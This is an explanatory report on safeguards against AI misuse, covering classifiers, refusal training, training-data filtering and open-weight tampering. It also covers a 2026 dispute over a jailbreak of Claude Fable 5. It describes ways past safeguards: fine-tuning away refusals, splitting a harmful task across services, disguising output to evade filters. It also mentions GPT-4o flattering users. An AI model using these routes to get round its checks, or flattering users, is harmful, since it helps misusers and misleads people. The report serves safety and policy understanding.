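# Model-independent safeguards against AI misuse, and why few exist beyond guardrails and red-teaming

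## What misuse safeguards are and where they act

Misuse of artificial intelligence is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse. AI companies train their models to decline certain requests, filter what users send and what the models produce, and close the accounts of customers who break their rules. These measures apply only to one model or one company's service, so they cannot stop someone from taking the same request to another model. A model-independent safeguard works whichever model the person used, without cooperation from that model's developer.

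The kinds of misuse at issue are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, fraud, and abusive imagery such as sexual pictures of real people made without their consent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, groups these under malicious use. The evidence differs a good deal by area. AI-assisted scams and abusive images are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common they are. AI companies have reported criminals and state-associated groups using their tools in cyberattacks. Concern about biological weapons rests largely on tests before release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

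Misalignment differs from misuse in that the AI system itself acts against what people intend, without anyone asking it to do harm. Some tools help with both problems, since a program that flags dangerous output can do so whatever the cause. But a safeguard attached to a misaligned model is at least where the fault is, whereas someone intent on fraud can switch from a model that refuses to help to one that complies.

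### Models, weights and access

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adapts the model to a task or changes how it answers. Developers also use it to teach refusal, which means declining harmful requests. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, a primer from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, Clifford writes that fine-tuning usually uses pairs of questions and suitable answers, or scores that people or other AI systems give to the model's own answers.

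A developer that keeps its model's weights closed holds them on machines that it or a partner controls. Customers reach the model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and can train away its refusals. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall the copies.

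The provider is the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. It may be the model's developer or a cloud company that offers models from many developers. The developer decides what goes into the weights, and the provider decides who gets an account and what passes through the service, so they can apply different safeguards.

### One request, five places to stop it

Suppose someone wants to break into a company's network and asks a chatbot for help. They need an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, and a program that exploits a flaw in one of the company's servers. Somebody could step in at several points between the person opening an account and doing the damage.

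Safeguards can start with the customer's account. Before granting access, a provider can check who the customer is, a practice that banks call know your customer, or KYC. It can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has verified. Once the account is open, the provider can monitor how the customer uses it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes a system that uses classifiers to detect harmful text and images in prompts and answers and grade their severity, then uses the results to look for recurring abuse. A customer whose requests keep setting off the filters may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. Monitoring an account over weeks can reveal a pattern of abuse even when no single message looks alarming. However, identity checks put off some legitimate users, raise privacy concerns, and can fail against stolen identities.

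The provider's filters act next. A guardrail is a filter or rule placed around a model that checks what goes in or comes out. Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a program that scores a text, or a model's internal state, for how likely it is to be harmful. In the break-in case, one classifier might score the request before it reaches the model, and another might score the draft email before it reaches the user. Classifiers that work on text are often language models themselves, either prompted or fine-tuned to judge a passage. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that works on the numbers the model computes while it processes a request. Probes add almost no delay and can pick up signs of misuse even when the visible text looks harmless.

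A classifier's performance is described by its true positive rate, the share of harmful requests it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Because most requests are harmless, even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who review the flags. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. A provider can reduce false positives by raising the score at which the classifier flags a request, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests.

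If the request passes the input filter, the outcome depends on the model's weights. Refusal training may lead the model to decline. The developer may also have removed dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learned what the person wants to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, notes in a report on safeguards that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Filtering the data targets the capability itself, but much of the knowledge it removes also has good uses. For example, a model that knows nothing about attacking software can't give much help to the people who defend it.

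A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming doesn't block requests itself, so its value depends on someone fixing the weaknesses it finds by changing the model's weights, the filters or the account rules.

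The fourth place is the host, the company whose computers run the model. When a developer serves its own model on its own machines, it is both provider and host, so the host is not a separate place for safeguards. The host is a different company when a cloud company offers other developers' models, or when a customer rents machines and loads an open-weight model onto them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is in use, finds that fine-tuning a model can remove the controls inside it, while controls that the platform runs outside it persist. As a host, Microsoft already requires customers to get its approval before they modify the guardrails or abuse monitoring on models that Azure sells.

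How much a host can do to prevent misuse depends on whether the person needs a host to run the model. Small models run on a home computer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and technical skill, which limits who can run them unaided. They argue in the framework, which the Chinese AI developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, that once a developer no longer controls access to its model, customer checks and usage monitoring fall to the websites that distribute the weights and the companies that deploy the model. Those sites and companies then become the main remaining points of control.

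The last safeguards act outside the AI system. The deceptive email has to get past the company's email filter. A stolen password is of little use if the login also requires a code from the employee's phone. The attack program fails if the company has already installed the patch that fixes the server's flaw. Similarly, someone who wants to build a biological weapon may have to order DNA from a supplier that screens its orders, and someone who spreads an abusive image needs a platform that will carry it. None of these checks requires anyone to know that the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

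Bengio and colleagues call this outer layer societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb and recover from harm. They caution that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harm, though some, such as procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists stronger resilience among the priorities for managing open-weight models, whose risks spread across borders once the weights are released.

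Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide the path to harm into three stages: a person gains a dangerous capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences while victims seek a remedy. They argue that intervening earlier tends to hinder more legitimate use. A model that produces no text about violence can't help someone discuss a war novel, whereas a social network that takes down an abusive image leaves other uses of the image generator alone. They therefore prefer later measures where those suffice. Restricting the capability becomes easier to justify when the possible harm is very severe, when later measures do little on their own, or when the restriction can single out misusers. Biological weapons are the obvious case for acting early, since a later remedy may come too late for many people.

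### Degrees of independence

The five places differ in how much protection remains when the person changes models. At one end are safeguards tied to a particular model's weights or internal state. An activation probe, for example, works on the internal numbers of the model it was trained for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it generally needs retraining for each new version, though the retraining can be quick. Refusal training is just as closely tied to one model, because its effect exists only in that model's weights.

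Portable safeguards can be attached to many models, but they protect only where someone chooses to attach them. Text filters are usually of this kind. Agentgateway's product documentation, *Azure AI Content Safety*, describes a Microsoft filter that can check the traffic of any language model, whether it runs on Azure, another company's cloud or the customer's own premises. This flexibility helps a business that wants to protect its own chatbot. But someone planning a crime has no reason to install the filter, and it does nothing about people who run a model without it.

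Safeguards at the far end work whatever model was used. The patched server is an example because, with the flaw gone, the attack fails whether the program came from a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a human programmer.

The patch is model-independent rather than merely portable because it sits with the intended victim, so an attacker cannot get around it by switching models. A text filter has to sit between the attacker and the model, on a route that the attacker picks. Like the filter, though, the patch protects only where someone installs it. The attacker can still look for another victim whose server is open, so even a fully model-independent safeguard can leave large gaps if few people adopt it.

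Safeguards at the account and the host fall somewhere in between. An account ban covers every model that the provider offers under that account, but it stops working once the person leaves the service. It therefore still counts as model-bound in the wider sense, which includes safeguards tied to a provider as well as those tied to a set of weights. A host's control can cover models from many developers at once, but only on the host's own machines.

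The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief on biological misuse sorts safeguards into three levels. Model-level safeguards change the model's weights, system-level ones monitor or restrict the model without changing it, and societal-level ones lie outside the AI system. These levels roughly match degrees of independence from the model, but system-level safeguards vary in how independent they are. A probe and a text filter are both system-level, for example, but only the filter can be moved to another developer's model in an afternoon.

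A safeguard can be durable and still protect only the model it is built into. Tse and colleagues regard filtering training data as one of the most durable defences available for open-weight models, because it is hard to retrain a model to know something it never learned. But even if a filtered model resists tampering well, someone who wants the missing knowledge can download a different model whose developer did no filtering.

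## How far deployed safeguards are tied to particular models

A safeguard is model-bound if it stops working when the user switches to another model, alters the model's weights, or leaves the provider's service. Published inventories largely support the claim that most safeguards are model-bound. The stronger claim, that such safeguards do nothing against someone who turns to another model, is true only when the other model is about as useful for the harm in question.

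### What the inventories contain

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by Duan, Kara and colleagues in August 2026, maps how leading developers try to prevent extreme misuse by non-state groups, meaning cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It covers five practices. Two of them, filtering the training data and post-training, shape the model itself. Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, including refusal training. Monitoring and access control operate at the provider's service. The fifth practice, pre-deployment evaluation, tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the results help the company decide whether to release it and on what terms.

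| Practice | Tied to | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model's weights | Switching to a model trained on unfiltered data, or a large amount of further training |
| Post-training | The model's weights | Switching to a model with weaker refusals, or a small amount of further training |
| Monitoring | The provider | Leaving the service |
| Access control | The provider | Leaving the service |
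| Pre-deployment evaluation | One model's release decision | Switching to a model whose developer decided differently |

None of the five survives all three moves. This is partly because the study surveyed what developers do, and such a survey is unlikely to find safeguards that don't need a developer.

Bengio and colleagues give a broader list of 17 technical safeguards. Six are used during a model's development and have to be applied to each model separately. Another seven monitor or control a model in use. They include content filters, monitors that check a model's written reasoning, and sandboxing, which keeps an AI agent from acting directly on the outside world. Nearly all seven work only where the operator has installed them. The exception is hardware-based monitoring, which checks what computations a machine is running. In principle it could cover any model on a suitably equipped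 machine, but it can't detect every kind of threat, and some versions need special chips.

The last four items on the list help investigators trace models and their output. Two of them need no help from the model's developer: software that detects AI-generated content, and methods for working out which model another descends from. These two only reveal what someone has already made, and Bengio and colleagues describe the detection software as sometimes unreliable. Together with one other item on the list, they bring the number that come close to being model-independent to three of the 17.

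Many filters are less closely tied to a model than this count suggests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) maps the tools available to people who build applications on open models, drawing on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners. It includes closed tools that work with open models, such as a moderation service from the French developer Mistral, and open tools that work with closed models. It also reports that many tools duplicate each other and often don't work together. This hurts developers who use open models most, because closed models usually come with filters. Although the tools can be used with different models, the map is meant for developers who want to deploy a model safely.

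Specialised biology models have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. These models learn from biological data and help scientists with tasks such as designing proteins. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, examined more than 360 models collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They found that fewer than 3% had safeguards, though the most capable models tended to have more.

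Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% have a documented safeguard. The set includes frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and 95% of these have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other biology models. The frontier models rely mostly on filters and access restrictions, which depend on the provider. The few biology-specific models with safeguards more often use post-training or filtered training data, whose effects stay with the weights.

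These percentages don't measure danger, because Epoch AI counted the safeguards that developers had documented and did not test whether they worked. Nearly half of the models are for protein engineering or for designing small molecules, such as drugs, and many of those may need no safeguard. Another study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, is a better guide to the gap. It rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Someone who already knows how to use one of these tools can do so even if a chatbot refuses to help.

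### The suspension of Fable 5

The central question in a June 2026 dispute was whether a safeguard's failure matters when other models offer the same help. On 9 June the US developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5, for the general public. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block potentially harmful hacking requests. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

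The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce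 the exploit demonstration.

This conclusion had some outside support, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

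The government still had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic says the model behind both products finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts. Only the safeguards kept that ability from Fable 5's users, and outsiders had found a way past them within three days. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* cites officials who feared that people could bypass the guardrails and who first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

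The disagreement is about whether the bypass could give access to abilities that no other model offered. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report did not involve such abilities, but it can't rule out that a more persistent attacker could have gone further by similar means. However, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

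Officials let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. According to *Fable's return and fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter about the negotiations of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

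The new classifier blocks one technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. That makes it harder to build on the technique and reach the advanced abilities the model shares with Mythos 5. But the flaws in Amazon's report are as easy to find with other models as they were before. Requests that the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify those flaws. The government's order also applied only to particular models. It made two models unavailable to every customer for nearly three weeks but left in use the weaker models that could do the same work.

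Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores low on one of the scale's criteria if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, already provide the same capability.

### Why open weights are the hard case

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, add a classifier and bring it back because it controlled the weights. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs such a model can train away its refusals, switch off outside filters or add harmful abilities. Nobody can monitor all the copies from one place or recall them.

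Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. The company could not have reversed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. That model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

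Refusals give little protection once a model's weights are public. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought refusals of unsafe requests to near 0% without making the model less capable on general tests. Casper and colleagues report that developers and hobbyists outside the laboratories have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

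The later a safeguard is added to a model, the easier it generally is to undo. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit safety techniques, compares the effort needed to make changes at each stage. Changing a filter at the point of use takes little skill or computing power. Changing what a model learned in post-training takes more skill and computing power, as well as access to the weights. Changing the original training data means retraining the model from scratch, which only well-funded organisations can do.

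Researchers have tried to make post-training harder to undo. They usually measure success by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a model withstands, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

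Few open-weight developers report trying any of this. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for the ten most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one per organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Only one, gpt-oss, came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None mentioned training to resist tampering, releasing the model in stages, or ways of tracing modified copies. These figures cover only what developers disclosed, so they may understate what developers do.

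A developer can't take back an open model, so the decision to release it matters a great deal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of biological, chemical or cyber capability. OpenAI trained versions of the model to test this, and its internal safety group concluded that they did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. OpenAI found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

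This second question makes sense for a single release, since holding back a model achieves little if an equivalent is already available. The comparison may have overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the competing models the same hostile training. But if every developer reasons this way, small additions to publicly available capability can add up to a large increase without any one release looking decisive.

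### Filtering what a model learns

Of the safeguards that developers can build into a model's weights, filtering the training data is the most likely to keep working after the weights are released. The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

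A keyword list first flagged documents that might be relevant. In the more careful version, a classifier then checked some of them and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

The researchers then tested the models with questions on biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test in which they rated each answer separately. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

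Next, the researchers attacked their own models by training them further on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. The main rival defence, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It weakened rapidly even under fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important tools for open models.

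A defence ten times better than a weak one may still not be much of a barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and Casper and colleagues warn that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. They leave open whether finding suitable training text would delay an attacker for longer. Epoch AI similarly says that someone with the right data can train an excluded capability back into a biology model if its weights are public.

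Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. The researchers note that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. They also suggest that the provider of a closed model could make use of this weakness by training the model without the sensitive knowledge and connecting it to a separate database only when serving trusted users.

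OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

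O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter rejected and compared models that were otherwise built alike. OpenAI halved some datasets, which can leave many facts in place, and compared two separately developed models. Its finding is good evidence against relying on light filtering but weaker evidence about thorough filtering. However, gpt-oss is much larger and more capable than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and researchers don't yet know whether larger, more capable models need stricter filtering because they learn more from the little that remains.

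In a review of the research, Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attack and defence overlap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds practical obstacles, including filtering errors and the many languages of internet text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* regards work on training data as a powerful way to control what models can do, but lists slow feedback as a drawback, since developers may discover a mistake only after an expensive training run.

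Filtering a model's training data protects only that model and, perhaps, later models built from it. About one in five of the biology models in Epoch AI's database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, so a gap in one widely used model's knowledge could carry over to many others. But unfiltered alternatives may be easy to find, since the documentation for four of the ten popular open-weight families that Casper and colleagues examined did not mention choosing data for safety.

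### Where the claim is too strong

"Most safeguards" should mean most of those that AI developers and providers use, because the inventories mostly leave out checks outside the AI system, such as software patches and the screening of DNA orders. For example, Bengio and colleagues discuss DNA screening under biological risks but not in their list of technical safeguards.

Account controls and text filters can cover several models, so it is also too strong to say that most of these measures are built into one. A person can avoid any of them by going elsewhere.

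How much that person gains by leaving depends on which other models are available. Blocking Fable 5 made little difference for the flaws described in Amazon's report, because weaker models could find them too. Its safeguards mattered much more for the advanced hacking abilities it shared with Mythos 5, since Anthropic knew of no other model that could match those abilities. A safeguard tied to one model is most useful while that model is more capable than every less protected alternative.

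That lead may not last long. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A delay of some months can still be valuable if people use the time. For example, software companies with early access to a model that is good at finding flaws can patch their products before a comparable model becomes available without safeguards.

Even when people can avoid a safeguard by switching models, some misusers won't, because they may not know about the alternatives or have the skill to run them. The UK AI Security Institute considers filters released alongside open-weight models worth having, even though users can easily disable them, because they still help against accidents and unsophisticated users.

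Safeguards on separate models can also provide collective protection. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of frontier language models have some documented safeguard, so someone who switches from one to another will probably face restrictions there too. These may be weaker, and a single capable model without effective safeguards is enough to let people bypass all the others. Only 1.4% of specialised biology models have a documented safeguard, so there is hardly any collective protection among them.

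## What a model-independent safeguard would have to do

A model-independent safeguard has to keep working when a person switches models, alters one or moves to another service. It therefore has to rely on evidence that appears whichever model the person uses, and it has to operate somewhere the person doesn't control.

### One attack, four routes

Suppose the person who wants to break into a company's network asks a chatbot for a deceptive email and a program that exploits a flaw in a server, and it declines. They can switch to another company's chatbot with weaker filters, or download an open-weight model that someone has already trained not to refuse. They could also have split the work from the start, asking one service for a polite email about an overdue invoice and another for help testing a server, without telling either about the other request.

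| Route | What the first provider can see | What the target company can see |
|---|---|---|
| Staying with the first chatbot | The whole request | The email, a login with a stolen password, an attack on the server |
| Switching to another company's chatbot | Only the request that the chatbot declined | The same |
| Running an altered open-weight model | Only the request that the chatbot declined | The same |
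| Dividing the task among services | At most one harmless-looking piece | The same |

The target company's view stays the same because all four routes end at its own inbox and its own server.

### Five requirements

To stop this person on any of the four routes, a safeguard would have to meet five requirements:

1. It has access to evidence that every route to the harm produces.
2. It can judge that evidence without the model's weights or the developer's help.
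3. It can act on the judgement.
4. The misuser can't remove it.
5. It spares legitimate users, at a bearable cost.

A model-independent safeguard has to rely on evidence that every route to a harm leaves, because a careful attacker will take any route that leaves none. That evidence depends on the harm. For a computer break-in it is the email and the traffic to the server, for some biological weapons it may be an order for DNA, and for fraud it is often a payment. A safeguard built on such evidence covers one kind of harm, whereas a chatbot's filters can cover fraud, weapons and abusive images at once. Some harms also leave very little for anyone else to see. For example, someone who blackmails a victim with a fabricated picture may never post it on a platform.

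The second requirement rules out activation probes, since nobody can attach one to a model running on the attacker's own computer. It also rules out watermarks, hidden statistical signals that a developer builds into its model's output, because the attacker can choose a model that doesn't add them. The company's mail system needs neither, because a link can lead to a fake login page no matter who or what wrote the text around it.

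Detection prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. A researcher who notices the fake login page can only report it, while the company that hosts the page can take it down. How quickly somebody has to act depends on the harm. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment the next day, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen.

A safeguard meets the fourth requirement only if someone other than the misuser controls it, such as the intended victim, a supplier, a bank or a platform. A filter that comes with an open-weight model doesn't meet it, because whoever runs the model can delete the filter. An attacker can't switch off a company's login checks but, as with the patched server, can look for a victim that doesn't have them.

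The last requirement makes the others difficult. A mail system that rejected every message would stop all phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) add in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that blocking too much can be dangerous. They suggest, without reporting a case, that a filter on a security tool might hide the unfamiliar approach someone needs to recognise a flaw. It also matters who bears the burden of a safeguard. A developer pays for its own classifier and its customers put up with the mistakes, but the burden of a check at the target's end falls on people who may never have used AI.

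These requirements often conflict. Evidence close to the harm tends to be clearer, but it leaves less time to act. Evidence that covers every route also includes much harmless activity, which leads to more false positives. A safeguard can also meet a requirement only in part. For example, a cloud host's text filter meets the first requirement only for models on that host's machines.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

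In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the information needed to recognise misuse usually lies outside the model. Their main example is phishing. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might mention a project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model never sees. To guarantee that it never wrote a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

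Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. Someone could ask a model that never writes anything false to summarise real news stories, then add misleading context themselves. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

Their biological example is less convincing now. They wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were practical, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without killing them. A year later, several developers could no longer rule out that their models would give novices real help. However, the argument about context doesn't depend on how much a model helps. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help one would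 have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

None of this misuse requires a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as potentially fixable, but a model that followed all its rules would still write the invoice email. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences include email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which defenders have been improving for a couple of decades.

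Safety engineers have traditionally taken a similar approach to other machines, assessing each system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, this context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of the most advanced AI models instead tends to examine the model apart from any application. The comparison is weaker for misuse, because a carmaker can specify the roads its car may drive on, but a model's developer can't specify what a criminal will do with an email.

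Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some content is harmful however it is used, and they think it is important that models refuse to generate child sexual abuse material. They also make an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. These exceptions also help model-independent safeguards, because if an image is itself the evidence, a platform can judge it without knowing the uploader's purpose or which model made it.

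They first listed sexual images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected. A model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing all intimate imagery. Many developers accept this because legitimate users lose far less when a model refuses all nude pictures than when it refuses all emails. The correction suggests a practical test for safeguards at the model. When the model lacks the context to tell good requests from bad ones, the test is how much legitimate users would lose if it refused them all.

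Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. He argues that some measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the context of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

Users often reveal their intent to the model, sometimes because they need to in order to get a useful answer. Someone who asks for an email that will trick an employee into revealing a password has made the purpose clear, and refusing that request doesn't hinder marketers. A model that carries out a whole operation has even more context. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine an automated attack that gathers information from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the account and copies out the data. A single model doing all of this would have plenty of evidence that something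 was wrong.

That evidence depends on the attacker being careless, though. A person can leave out the purpose, invent an innocent one, or give each step to a different model. The objection therefore shows that safeguards at the model can catch people who reveal themselves, who may be a large share of misusers, but not that they can catch someone who knows what those safeguards detect.

The other objection is that blocking misuse at the source is cheaper. A few large providers can train their models to refuse, whereas defending against fake images or phishing involves every platform, mail system and user. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They write that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", since people can no longer treat a realistic picture as evidence that something happened. They also cite the least-cost-avoider principle, the legal idea that whoever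 can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should be responsible for doing so. On that basis they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

The saving from a model's safeguard shrinks when a comparable model lacks it, because society then has to pay for the downstream defence as well. The objection is therefore strongest for capabilities that only a few closed models have, and weakest for tasks that almost any model can do, such as writing a persuasive email.

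Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation on account monitoring also shows that their title is too strong. A provider reviewing an account may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes a real attack to compare them with, so it can judge intent better than a model answering one message. That context is outside the model but inside the provider's service, so a safeguard can have enough context to judge well and still be model-bound.

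### Why no filter can fully police meaning

More context would improve filters, but any filter also has mathematical limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which look for patterns such as words on a banned list, from semantic rules, which depend on what a text means or does. A ban on instructions for committing crimes is semantic. The paper examines whether a filter could ever enforce a semantic rule perfectly.

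For computer programs, the answer comes from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is of a given kind. The only exceptions are kinds of behaviour that all programs share or that none have. Amer and colleagues adapt the proof to harmful actions. A program could run a calculation and do damage only if the calculation finishes. To classify every such program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether its calculation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

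The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and outputs, which are finite. They argue that the practical problem is still hard, and cite the difficulty of detecting viruses designed to evade detection.

The paper's next result does apply to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer when the user asks, and that the user can turn the disguised text back into the original. It also assumes that a filter should block the disguised version of any forbidden text, since the user gets the same content either way. The filter has access only to the output and has no information about which disguises the user can undo.

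Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a forbidden text in disguise. Glukhov and colleagues prove this by pairing some permitted texts one to one with forbidden ones and treating the pairing as the disguise. A filter that must never pass a disguised forbidden text would have to block the permitted texts in those pairs. Since any permitted text could be paired this way, the only consistent rules are to permit everything or block everything.

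This proof concerns filters that are never wrong, and no real filter meets that standard. In practice, a filter can treat strange-looking output as suspicious, at the risk of some mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues note that the proof also doesn't hold for a system that examines the user's request as well as the output, although recognising a harmful request can again involve predicting what a program will do.

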